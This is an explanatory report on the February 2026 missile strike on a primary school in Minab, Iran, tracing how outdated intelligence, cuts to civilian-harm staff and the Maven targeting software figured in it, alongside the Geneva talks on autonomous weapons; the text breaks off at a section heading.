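# The Minab school strike and the March 2026 debate on autonomous weapons

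## The school strike in Minab and the weapons talks in Geneva

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran about 25 kilometres from the Strait of Hormuz. More than 150 people died, about 120 of them children. The evidence points to the United States as the attacker, although the US government has not formally accepted the blame. On 2 March, diplomats met in Geneva for a week of talks on autonomous weapons. The timing was a coincidence, since governments had set the dates in 2025. But within two weeks reporters were asking whether artificial intelligence had helped to put the school on a US target list, and the strike became an example cited in the debate over what rules AI in war needs.

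### The morning of 28 February

US and Israeli strikes began across Iran at about 9:45 a.m. local time on a Saturday during Ramadan. Saturday is a school day in Iran. According to a reconstruction by Associated Press (2026), teachers and administrators decided to send the children home after hearing that Tehran was being bombed, and called parents on landlines. A Minab resident told Amnesty International (2026) that the calls began at around 10:00. At about 10:15, the government ordered every school in the country to close.

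There was not enough time to empty the building. Many pupils came from villages outside the city, and their families first had to find a car. Teachers stayed with the children who were still waiting. One father who lived nearby collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven, who told him that their own father was on the way. A resident told the Associated Press that he heard the explosions ten minutes later.

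The governor of Hormozgan province said the strike happened at 10:45, and many early reports repeated that time. It probably happened about half an hour later. A satellite photograph taken at 10:23 shows the school intact, which is consistent with the governor's time, but two witnesses described a later attack. According to his account in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Abdollah Karyanipak got a call from the school, arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the front door for his two children when the attack began. An injured teacher, Fooziyeh Zakeri, remembered the first missile at around 11:16, according to Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian harm in war. The first social media posts about the strikes appeared shortly after 11:30.

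The most detailed chronology comes from Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, that reconstructs attacks from images and testimony. It published its findings with Sky News on 16 July. According to Samaneh Moafi, its assistant director of research, in Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”*, nine strikes landed in about a minute and a half, starting at around 11:20. The first hit a spot 130 metres from the school. Mohammad Taha, a nine-year-old who was playing in the yard, ran to his classroom for safety. The fourth strike hit the school ten seconds after the first, and he was among those killed.

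Bellingcat, a collective that investigates using public images, had already found much the same pattern in a video that Iran's foreign ministry released in March. In *Two Waves of Bombing*, its researchers counted at least ten impacts in 50 seconds. The fourth came nine seconds after the first and landed in the area of the school. The camera was two and a half kilometres away, so they could not tell from the video alone whether that missile hit the school or a military building about 100 metres from it. They used other footage from the scene, with shadows that matched those in the video, to conclude that the school was among the buildings hit that morning.

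The strikes then paused. Videos from between 12:30 and 1:15 p.m. show families and aid workers pulling children from the rubble, and by about 1:45 Iranian news channels were reporting an attack on a girls' school. That afternoon more missiles hit the military compound next door. Bellingcat used the direction of the shadows to place the afternoon footage between 1:30 and 2:30. The New York Times (2026) put the renewed attack somewhat earlier, within about two hours of the first strikes. Early accounts missed the gap. The US public broadcaster GBH (2026), for example, reported that a missile had hit a clinic in the compound "shortly after" the school, because the clip showed smoke already rising from the school. The length of the pause matters for assigning blame, and Moafi argues that US forces had ample time to discover what they had hit before they fired again.

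It is still unclear whether one, two or three missiles hit the school. Human Rights Watch (2026) said only "at least one", a spokesman for Iran's education ministry said three, and Associated Press could not determine the number after four months. Most survivors remember two, the number a UN fact-finding mission accepted in September. Zakeri said the second came less than a minute after the first; Zahra, an eleven-year-old pupil, said a few seconds. The survivors' accounts are consistent with a second direct hit, but also with a near miss, since missiles were landing every few seconds and the nearest target inside the compound was only 74 metres away.

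The phrase "double tap", military slang for a second strike on the same spot that hits survivors or rescuers, has added to the confusion because people use it for two separate events. Middle East Eye (2026), citing Red Crescent medics and a bereaved parent, used it for a second missile that hit the school. A Red Crescent doctor quoted by Airwars said that after the first explosion the principal moved a group of pupils into the prayer room and phoned their parents, and that the second missile then hit that room. That would have taken minutes, but Zakeri and Zahra describe a gap of seconds. The released video of the morning shows no gap of minutes, though it may not cover the whole attack. Other people use the phrase for the afternoon wave, which certainly came while rescuers were working nearby. The footage of that wave covers only the southern part of the compound, where missiles hit the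 clinic and two military buildings, so it doesn't show a further hit on the school or rule one out.

### A school on the edge of a base

The compound belongs to the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which operates alongside Iran's regular army and protects the country's political system. Amnesty identifies the unit as the Asif Missile Brigade, responsible for coastal defence. A satellite image from October 2013 shows a single perimeter wall with raised guard posts around the whole site, including the building that later burned. Shiva Amelirad, who represents an Iranian teachers' union council abroad, told Amnesty that this building had once been the base's command headquarters. Nobody outside Iran has established exactly when it became a school.

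Human Rights Watch examined about 40 satellite images from the past 25 years and dated the school's separation from the base to 2016. Between February and September of that year, builders put up an inner wall between the two and opened a street entrance with no guard post. Two watchtowers less than 50 metres from the school building were also removed that year. Forensic Architecture dates the removal of the military features slightly earlier, to October 2015. Amnesty counted three separate gates by October 2016. The yard had football pitch markings by August 2017, and by 2018 the walls were pink and blue to mark the girls' and boys' sections. Boys had lessons on the ground floor and girls on the floor above.

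Much of the neighbourhood was civilian too. Moafi lists a clinic, a cultural centre, a café, a supermarket and a car wash, many of them with active social media accounts. The school's website had photographs of book fairs and new year celebrations, some taken weeks before the strike. Her team used them to build a 3D model of the interior, including the decorations in each classroom, then searched it room by room for a hidden military use and found none. Human Rights Watch also found no evidence of military use, but noted that its researchers could not safely speak to witnesses.

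The school still had links to the Guard, however. More than 30 Iranian schools share its name, Shajareh Tayyebeh ("good tree"). According to Amelirad, the state set them up for families close to the Guard and other state institutions, and they teach the Guard's worldview more openly than ordinary schools do. Some of the Minab pupils were children of officers at the base. Others came from poor local families, many from the Baluch minority, which the Iranian state often represses. Amnesty and Human Rights Watch fault the Iranian authorities for leaving a school next to a military site, though neither treats that as an excuse for hitting the school. It is unclear how much military activity still took place in the compound.

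### Counting the dead

Published tolls rose steeply for a week and then, in April, fell. Airwars and Associated Press have collected most of the figures.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Iran's state broadcaster | 40 dead |
| 28 February | Governor of Minab | 51 pupils dead |
| 28 February | Doctors at the local hospital | At least 108 bodies |
| 1 March | Education ministry | 149 pupils dead |
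| 4 March | State media | 168 dead |
| Early March | Iranian media, as Western outlets quoted them | Up to 175 or 180 dead |
| 9 April | Prosecutor of Minab County | 156 dead |
| 8 October | Airwars | At least 157 dead, all named |

The condition of the bodies explains much of this. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that about 40 per cent of them could not be identified at first. Parents recognised sons by a pair of socks or the name on a pencil case, and many families had to wait for DNA tests. When the prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, he attributed the change to "detailed investigations". The most likely reason is that officials had counted some remains twice.

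The prosecutor's list is the most exact from an official source. It consists of 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 female teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door, and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars does not rely on government lists alone, so its researchers looked for independent evidence of every name, such as a funeral notice or an interview with a relative. In an earlier round they could match 152 of the 156 victims. By October they had 157 names, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. They use 157 as their minimum death toll, which excludes a driver whose name they never found, and 168 as their maximum. The prosecutor's total is therefore close to the Airwars minimum, and both cover largely the same people. At least 95 others were injured.

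The older death toll of 168 has remained in use despite being corrected. Amnesty used it in its March investigation, while noting that it could not confirm it, and Iran's footballers wore "#168" pins when they arrived for the World Cup. The claim that the strike killed "more than 150 girls" is also still repeated, and is more misleading. It dates from the first days after the strike, when Iranian officials spoke of a girls' school and 150 dead schoolgirls. By the prosecutor's count, more boys than girls died, and 36 of the dead were not pupils. It is accurate to say that the strike killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children.

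### Who fired the missiles

Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war, and foreign investigators could not reach the site in the weeks that followed. They worked from satellite images, videos, photographs of debris and statements from the two attacking militaries.

The pattern of damage was the first sign that the attacker had used guided weapons and a list of individual buildings, and that the hits did not come from stray missiles. Human Rights Watch found that eight to ten buildings in and around the compound had each taken a direct hit, several through a small round hole in the roof. Amnesty counted twelve struck or damaged structures besides the school, whose western half had collapsed in flat layers, as happens when a building is hit from above.

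On 8 March Iran's Mehr news agency published a clip of a missile diving into the compound. Bellingcat was the first to report on the footage and identified the weapon as a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile that neither Israel nor Iran has. Tomahawks fly up to about 1,000 miles along a route programmed before launch. The Irish Times' *US Tomahawk hit naval base beside Iranian school, new video shows* (2026) recounts that The New York Times checked the clip against new satellite images and that two weapons specialists agreed that the missile was a Tomahawk.

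This evidence is stronger for the compound than for the school. The missile in the clip hit the clinic, and Bellingcat's later analysis of shadows showed that it did so in the afternoon, when the school was already in ruins. Extending the evidence to the school is a reasonable inference, because the two buildings were on the same site and were hit on the same day with the same pattern of precise strikes. On 9 March, Iranian state television showed photographs of missile fragments that it said came from the school. The New York Times matched a contract number on one fragment to a Tomahawk contract, and OSMP's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran* notes markings that fit the US Defense Department's way of labelling parts. But no independent investigator has confirmed where Iranian officials collected the fragments.

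The location of the strike also helps identify the likely attacker. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters on 4 March that the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln and its escorts had been attacking Iran's naval forces along the southern coast, and the map behind him marked strikes in an area that included Minab. Two days earlier he had said that Tomahawks from US ships opened the attack at sea. The Israeli military told Human Rights Watch that it was "not aware" of any strikes of its own in the area. Even before the Tomahawk clip appeared, *Deadly school strike in Iran raises questions over US operation*, a New York Times analysis reprinted by SigmaLive, had concluded from such statements that US forces were the most likely attackers.

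The most telling evidence has come from inside the US military. On 11 March The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and traced the mistake to outdated target data. Airwars records that by June the United States had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the Guard base, which falls short of an admission. Associated Press reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck, but that more than 120 days later the Pentagon had published no findings. It had still published none in September, when the UN mission found reasonable grounds to hold the United States responsible for the strike and to call it a war crime.

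President Donald Trump has offered several other explanations. On 7 March he told a reporter that the strike "was done by Iran", whose munitions he called "very inaccurate". In June he said that missiles had been "flying all over the place" and that he did not think the United States was to blame. In July he suggested to Fox News that images of the missile fragments might be AI-generated. The claim about Iran is inconsistent with the timing as well as the weapon. A stray Iranian missile would have had to land squarely on the school's roof within seconds of a series of precise hits on the buildings around it. There is some reason to be wary of images from Iranian state media, and Bellingcat found added annotations and a few transposed frames in one of the foreign ministry's videos. But the missile impact in that video also appears in a separate clip from a different angle, and commercial satellite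 companies photographed the ruins independently of Tehran.

### What the governments in Geneva were there to do

The talks that opened on 2 March took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols are separate agreements that each ban or restrict one kind of weapon, such as landmines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. The member states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, in recent years through a Group of Governmental Experts, a meeting of national delegations that campaigners and the Red Cross also attend.

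The group's mandate, as quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, is to work out by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument", but "without prejudging its nature". (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.) Elements are the parts of an agreement: a description of the weapons in question, what states must not do with them, and what states must do. The second phrase leaves open whether the elements will ever go into a treaty or only into a political declaration. Governments that want a ban and governments that want no new law at all could both accept that wording, and their disagreement carried over into the talks.

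Under consensus, the chair does not call a vote, and a text passes if no delegation formally objects, so a single state can block a text that every other state supports. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, reported for Reuters that Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose a new binding instrument because they consider existing law sufficient. Nobody in the talks disputes that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. Supporters of new rules answer that existing law puts duties on states and people, not on machines, and may leave nobody accountable when a machine makes the choice.

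Delegates at the March session discussed the "rolling text", a draft of the elements that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revises as the talks go on. They had the version of 18 December 2025. It deals with systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention, "engage" meaning attack. To keep their use within the law, it proposes "context appropriate human judgment and control", a phrase in which almost every word is open to dispute.

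An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that gathers data and suggests or ranks targets, but a person decides whether to attack. Maven, the AI-enabled targeting software that the US military used in the Iran war, is a decision-support system, but the rolling text is about autonomous weapons.

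No one expected the March session to adopt anything. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the group had ten days of meetings in 2026, five from 2 to 6 March and five from 31 August to 4 September, when its mandate ran out. The first week was for working through the December draft so that the chair could write a better one for the second week. He issued the new draft on 5 June. Alongside the formal meetings, research institutes held briefings on how armies buy military AI and how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons in realistic scenarios, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots presented its recommendations.

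The treaty's Review Conference in November had the power to open negotiations on a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In den Bosch told Le Poidevin in the first week of March that governments would realistically miss that date, and that without agreement in Geneva some of them might write a treaty elsewhere.

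## How the school passed from an intelligence file to a missile

Five days after the March session in Geneva ended, three news organisations published accounts of what had gone wrong in Minab. The New York Times broke the story on 11 March, reporting the preliminary finding that the target data were outdated. Later that day Ali and Stewart (2026), in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, reported for Reuters that two sources had confirmed the data were outdated. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people for a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Larger disclosures came on 7 July, when CNN reported that commanders had gone ahead despite warnings that their data were old, and on 18 September, when Bloomberg described the unpublished findings of the Pentagon's own inquiry.

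Almost everything in these reports comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have wanted to shift the blame to another office or to the software. Several outlets have summarised the Bloomberg report. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) is a detailed summary in a partisan newsletter. Its headline goes well beyond the text, which describes a "cascade of preventable failures" and lists reliance on AI as one of three. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), in The New Indian Express, gives much the same causes: old intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, a compressed schedule and heavy reliance on AI.

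Before a US strike, intelligence analysts normally enter the site in a database and keep the record up to date. Planners then nominate it for attack, lawyers and civilian-harm specialists review it, weapons staff choose a munition, and a senior commander approves the strike. Officials have described the early steps for the Minab school in some detail but have said almost nothing about the later ones.

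### The record in the database

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps a database of thousands of possible enemy locations. Each location has a "basic encyclopedia" (BE) number and an agency that must keep its information current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that responsibility for the Minab building probably fell to either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Many DIA analysts work inside CENTCOM, but the same person thought the number of targets could have overwhelmed them.

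The central database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it still relies heavily on manual input, and an automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, American target data were already sometimes ten or twenty years out of date.

The Minab record dated from when the school building was part of the naval base, and nobody changed it when builders walled the school off. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and flagged them, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that analysts reviewed the building several times but nobody corrected the entry. In a letter of 24 July to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, complained that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target after the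 analyst raised the concern (Senator Kaine's office, 2026).

Old pictures are only part of the explanation. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But according to Erfan, the school's painted walls and football pitch were already visible in satellite images from 2018. If both dates are right, anyone who looked closely at even the old imagery could have recognised a school, and the mistake lay in the description analysts had attached to the site years before. CNN's sources mentioned decade-old information, which may refer to that description.

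Yuan (2026), who summarised the CNN report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions newer images in which several people seem to be playing in the schoolyard. They date from December 2025, about two months before the strike.

### From the record to the strike list

Before the military attacks a site listed in the database, officers at CENTCOM have to turn the entry into a target with exact coordinates, checking the DIA's information as they do so. The New York Times reported that officers sometimes skip this check early in a war. Human Rights Watch (2026), citing the newspaper's report, says that officers created the coordinates for the Minab strike from outdated DIA data. The military's investigators also examined the role of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the armed forces.

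Officials disagree about what the planners thought they were hitting. One told the Post that the building had been identified as a factory and was an approved target. A second knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but could not say whether the missile had hit the school by mistake or the planners had confused the school with the depot. A third said only that there had been "some confusion" at first about why the building was on the list. CNN's sources, in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, said that US forces had meant to hit the nearby Revolutionary Guard facility. The phrase "targeting error" in *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) could describe any of these accounts.

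The first version fits the physical evidence best, because the hits on the school and the compound were so precise. The missile probably went where the planners sent it, and they had the wrong description of the building. That is compatible with the version in which they were aiming at the Guard base, since anyone working from the old record would have taken the school for part of the base.

It is less clear when the building was added to the target list. The United States has drawn up plans for a war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. But planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, and the Post could not find out whether the school was among them. Many of the locations on the US and Israeli lists came from Israeli intelligence, though two Israeli officials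 said that nobody had discussed or cross-checked this target with the Israeli military. The repeated reviews that Kaine describes suggest that the building was listed before those last weeks.

CNN's report of 7 July covers the last stage before the war, when commanders turned these records into a strike list. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had built-in alerts about old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that senior officers received messages that the information behind the targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as quoted from the report by Common Dreams, a progressive American news site. The officers put the sites on the strike list anyway. Two of the three sources said the reason was "expediency", because the commanders did not want to hold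 up the supply of targets at the start of the war.

According to Yuan, Pentagon leaders kept pushing lower-ranking officers to deliver targets quickly, both shortly before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts first updated the records for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that could directly threaten US forces. Many lower-priority records, including the one for the Minab building, were not updated. Both MIDB and MARS showed that these records needed updating before use.

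These warnings were less specific than some headlines suggest. An alert that a record is old applies to many targets at once and does not show that one of them is a school. The only known warning that did so was the analyst's 2019 note, which never reached the commanders. Still, a commander who overrides an age warning for a whole group of targets accepts that some of the records will be wrong, without knowing which.

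### What Maven and Claude did

The Maven software helped the planners build their lists. In its first years, the program searched drone footage of Middle Eastern battlefields for possible militant hideouts, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, developed it into a much broader planning tool, the Maven Smart System, which combines surveillance, logistics, sensor and intelligence data on a dashboard for commanders. In late 2024, the system gained Claude, a large language model from the AI company Anthropic.

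A commander can ask the combined system for particular types of target, such as radar stations, missile batteries, communications nodes or senior enemy officers, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can go through the damage reports. The Post reported that in the planning for Iran, Maven suggested targets, ranked them by priority and supplied precise coordinates. Two people familiar with its use said that pairing Maven with Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations.

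Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, made a similar point in public on 11 March, after his forces had hit 5,500 targets. He said that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and added, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the number of targets at more than 1,000 for the first 24 hours and at 13,000 for the first month. The first figure works out at one target struck about every minute and a half, but planners had longer than that for each site. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying targets beforehand. The scale still affected what people asked of the software. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that militaries use such systems mainly to generate as many potential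 high-value targets as possible.

Much less is publicly known about Claude's part in this. The Post says that the American version of Maven uses Claude to process classified information, but does not specify which tasks Claude performed. In June a US government legal brief disclosed that the Pentagon was also using Grok, Elon Musk's AI model, in Maven for operations against Iran, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*. Anthropic forbids the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The administration called these limits a "supply chain risk", and by March it was replacing Claude with rival models.

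All of this concerns the campaign as a whole. The Post wrote that Maven identified the targets for the US operation, which, taken literally, would include the school. But the former defence official who expected the site to be on an older list said so to caution against that conclusion. CENTCOM, Anthropic and Palantir declined to tell the Post whether AI had a role in the school strike.

Bloomberg's September report was more specific about Minab. According to Erfan, an order for an extensive assault in the last days of February left staff with far less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars. They used Maven to build and vet proposed target lists in minutes, work that had once taken hours. Some people at CENTCOM expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence like that on file for Minab, but it did not. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also names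 reliance on AI-assisted targeting as a contributing cause. Erfan says Maven let a bad record through but does not claim that it recommended the school.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But after the strike, it gave Maven a new function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and can "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Erfan treats this as close to an admission. It more strongly suggests that the earlier version had no such function. If so, some CENTCOM staff were relying on a check that did not exist. Whether that counts as an AI error depends on how the term is defined.

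It is also unclear how this fits with CNN's report. If the databases already marked the Minab record as out of date, either the people working in Maven saw the mark and went ahead, or the mark did not carry over from one system to the other. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI from 2017, told the Post that giving the model current, accurate data had been the biggest challenge since Maven began. He also said that catching bad targets is "what targeteers are paid to do".

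### Legal and civilian-harm review

Legal advisers have to review a target before a commander approves it, whether an analyst or an AI tool proposed it. Nobody has disclosed what the lawyers read about the Minab building, or whether they looked at it again before the war. Three people who know the process told the Post that older targets may not have had a fresh review, given the speed and scale of the campaign. A review might not have helped much, because a lawyer who reads that a building is a factory or an arms depot on a Guard base has little reason to object.

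Civilian-harm specialists are better placed to question the description itself, because their job is to find out who lives, works or studies in and around a proposed target. By February 2026 few of them were left, because the Pentagon had dismantled most of their units on Hegseth's orders. Erfan, following Bloomberg, puts the cut in staff at roughly 90 per cent. Fewer than 20 people still did this work across the whole department, and the team at CENTCOM had gone from ten people to one.

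No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets on its first day, and the one person left could not have reviewed each of them. A larger team, even one of ten people, could not have studied them all in the final days either, but it could have worked through the older lists in the months before. The information was not hard to find. Ali and Stewart established from archived copies of the school's official website that the school stood next to a Guard compound.

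The cuts therefore removed a second opinion by people whose job was not to produce targets. The remaining safeguards were the officers who set the coordinates, the lawyers and the commander, who were all likely to start from the same database record of the building.

### Weapon, approval and launch

Once a target has passed review, staff match it to a weapon and estimate the likely harm to people and buildings nearby. No such estimate for Minab is public. If the planners took the school for a factory or a depot, the estimate would not have included the pupils inside. Because a Tomahawk follows a preset route, where it hit depended largely on the coordinates.

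Usually a three-star commander (a lieutenant general or vice admiral) approves a target, or someone more senior if it is sensitive. A known school would surely have counted as sensitive, unlike a minor building on a naval base. The Post could not establish who approved this target, and CNN's sources referred only to senior commanders.

The missiles hit Minab an hour or more after the first strikes on Iran. As Human Rights Watch points out, the law of war requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. That can only happen if someone is checking the target, and none of the officials in these reports described a final check of the site before launch. According to Erfan, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. One of CNN's sources said that officials knew "within days" how the mistake had happened: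 "It was obviously old info."

### The unpublished inquiry

The US military normally assesses a strike's results in three stages. Egypt Independent's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), a reprinted CNN story, reports that analysts finished the first two within a week of the Minab strike. Those stages cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target, and they indicated that the United States had struck the school. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. Three sources told CNN that this review almost always follows a noteworthy strike, but as of early July nobody had ordered it.

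Instead the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026), it would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the attack. A US official told CNN that the investigators came from outside CENTCOM and that CENTCOM received their findings in April. CNN's other sources said CENTCOM then restricted access to the interviews to a handful of officers, and one said it had "locked down the investigation". These sources thought the interviews could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran avoid similar mistakes.

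The US official gave another explanation, saying that the formal investigation was supposed to replace the third stage of the assessment, and that the delay after April occurred because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. This is consistent with what has since come out about the analyst's note and the repeated reviews, but it does not explain why officers who were still choosing targets could not see the interviews. One of CNN's sources also disputed the claim that the two reviews could not run at the same time.

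Members of Congress have pressed for the results since the spring. At a hearing in May, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Admiral Cooper that in earlier cases the military had quickly acknowledged its mistakes, even before it had worked out how to prevent another. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon publish its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In his letter eleven days later, Kaine asked when the report would come and what procedures the department has for reviewing its target lists.

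In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, when O'Connor wrote about the use of AI in the war. The public still does not know who approved the building as a target, or whether the proposal first came from an analyst, a planner or Maven.

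## What "AI targeting error" can mean, and what the evidence supports

Since the first week of March, people have used "AI targeting error" to make at least four different claims about Minab. One is that software wrongly identified the school as a military site. The others are that the software passed on an old human mistake, that officers relied on it and skipped their own checks, and that it made targeting too fast for anyone to review the targets properly. More than one of these can be true, but each needs its own evidence, and none of the records that would settle them has been published.

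| Claim | What would have to be true | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | Software, and not a person, first classified the building as military | The history of the building's database entry |
| Uncaught old data | The wrong entry reached Maven, which proposed the site without a warning | Maven's logs for the site |
| Over-reliance | Staff left out a check because they trusted Maven | Interviews with the staff who handled this target |
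| Excessive speed | Software cut the time for review so far that reviewers had no real chance to spot a school | The number of reviewers and the minutes they spent on this target |

### How a theory turned into a headline

Suspicion of AI came before any evidence about this target. In his Philadelphia Inquirer column *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (2026), Will Bunch recalled that the debate began as soon as The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon was using Claude to find and rank targets in Iran. Claude's developer, Anthropic, had also quarrelled publicly with the Pentagon days before the war. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) thinks this quarrel is why people suspected AI here but not after earlier American strikes on civilians.

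In the first days of March, Futurism, a technology news site, asked the Pentagon whether an AI system had suggested the school. The Pentagon referred the question to CENTCOM, which gave no further information. Futurism fairly reported this as a refusal to say, but the refusal was weak evidence either way because officials were declining to answer almost every question about the strike.

On 6 March This Week in Worcester, a local news site in Massachusetts, published the first story to suggest that an AI program itself had made an error. A user posted it to the technology forum Hacker News under the headline *AI Error May Have Contributed to Girl's School Bombing in Iran*. A passage that another user quoted there describes an "immediate theory" that the AI program had "included the school's position based on older, archived intelligence". One reader pointed out that the site called the story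 an exclusive but named no sources. On 11 March The New York Times confirmed that the intelligence was old, but nobody confirmed that an AI program had included the school's position.

AI Productivity's *Pentagon Investigates Whether AI Targeting Error Led to Iran School Bombing* summarised the Worcester story for people who use AI at work, but was less cautious than the original. The site acknowledged that details "remain limited", then suggested that this might be one of the clearest cases in which "a specific algorithmic error has been identified", although no one had identified such an error.

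Zee News' *The algorithm's fatal flaw* went further: the Indian broadcaster asked in its introduction whether the strike was a military mistake or an AI "hallucination", and captioned a photograph "Inside the AI failure that decimated a girls' school in Iran". The article cites no source for an AI failure. It lists three ways in which a system could have gone wrong "if an AI system were responsible": outdated data, confusion between civilian and military buildings, and a strike authorised without human review. The first resembles what later came out. But "hallucination" is the wrong word for outdated data, because it means output with no basis in the data, and the Minab entry was based on data about ten years out of date.

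Two better-sourced reports appeared on 11 March. The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, but that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected a common human error. The Post described Maven's role in the campaign but not in this strike. The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint shows that the Post's editors put the passage on how the two militaries built their target lists under the subheading "AI-generated targets", although much of the passage is about a database that people maintain.

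Other outlets then repeated these reports with the doubts removed or blurred. Futurism stressed that the military was investigating AI. It reported that officials blamed human error "regardless of the outcome", but left out their point that technology probably was not the cause. On the antiwar site ScheerPost, Joshua Scheer first wrote that the school "may have appeared" on a list that AI had helped to generate, but his last paragraph said the children had died "because AI thought it was a military site". The headline of IBTimes UK's *US at Fault for Bombing Iran School* also mentions "AI Factors", but the article contains only general remarks about AI in war, and the only cause it gives for the Minab strike is outdated data.

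More than 120 House Democrats separated two questions that most headlines had combined. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 March, reported by Common Dreams, they asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it.

The same thing happened in September, after Bloomberg described the Pentagon's inquiry. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) appeared on the same day as Erfan's newsletter, with nearly the same headline. The article's summary lists outdated intelligence and cuts to civilian-harm staff alongside reliance on Palantir's software. The Pentagon had not publicly blamed anyone, because it had not released the review.

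### Who first called the school a military site

Most of the headlines imply that AI misidentified the school as a military target, but the evidence against this is strong. According to The New York Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency's "target coding" already labelled the building as a military target when the agency passed its data to CENTCOM. Claude cannot have made the original mistake, because an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site no longer matched its record, and Claude did not become part of Maven until late 2024. An earlier program could in principle have made it, but the building had once been part of the base, which explains the label without any software.

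The best evidence on the other side is in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. This claim is stronger than Erfan's, but it is second-hand, and the outlet illustrated the article with an AI-generated picture of the ruins. If the claim is correct, Maven did more than store the record. It still does not show that Maven misidentified the school, because in the same account the military's records listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility before Maven recommended it.

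Some of the confusion comes from the word "identify". According to the Arms Control Association, senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven "to identify top-priority targets". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. A program can identify targets in this sense by selecting known sites from a database and ranking them. Deciding from a satellite image that a building is a barracks is a different task, and no published account describes Maven or Claude doing that at Minab. The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but helps find "points of interest" for intelligence officers.

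### An old mistake that the software passed on

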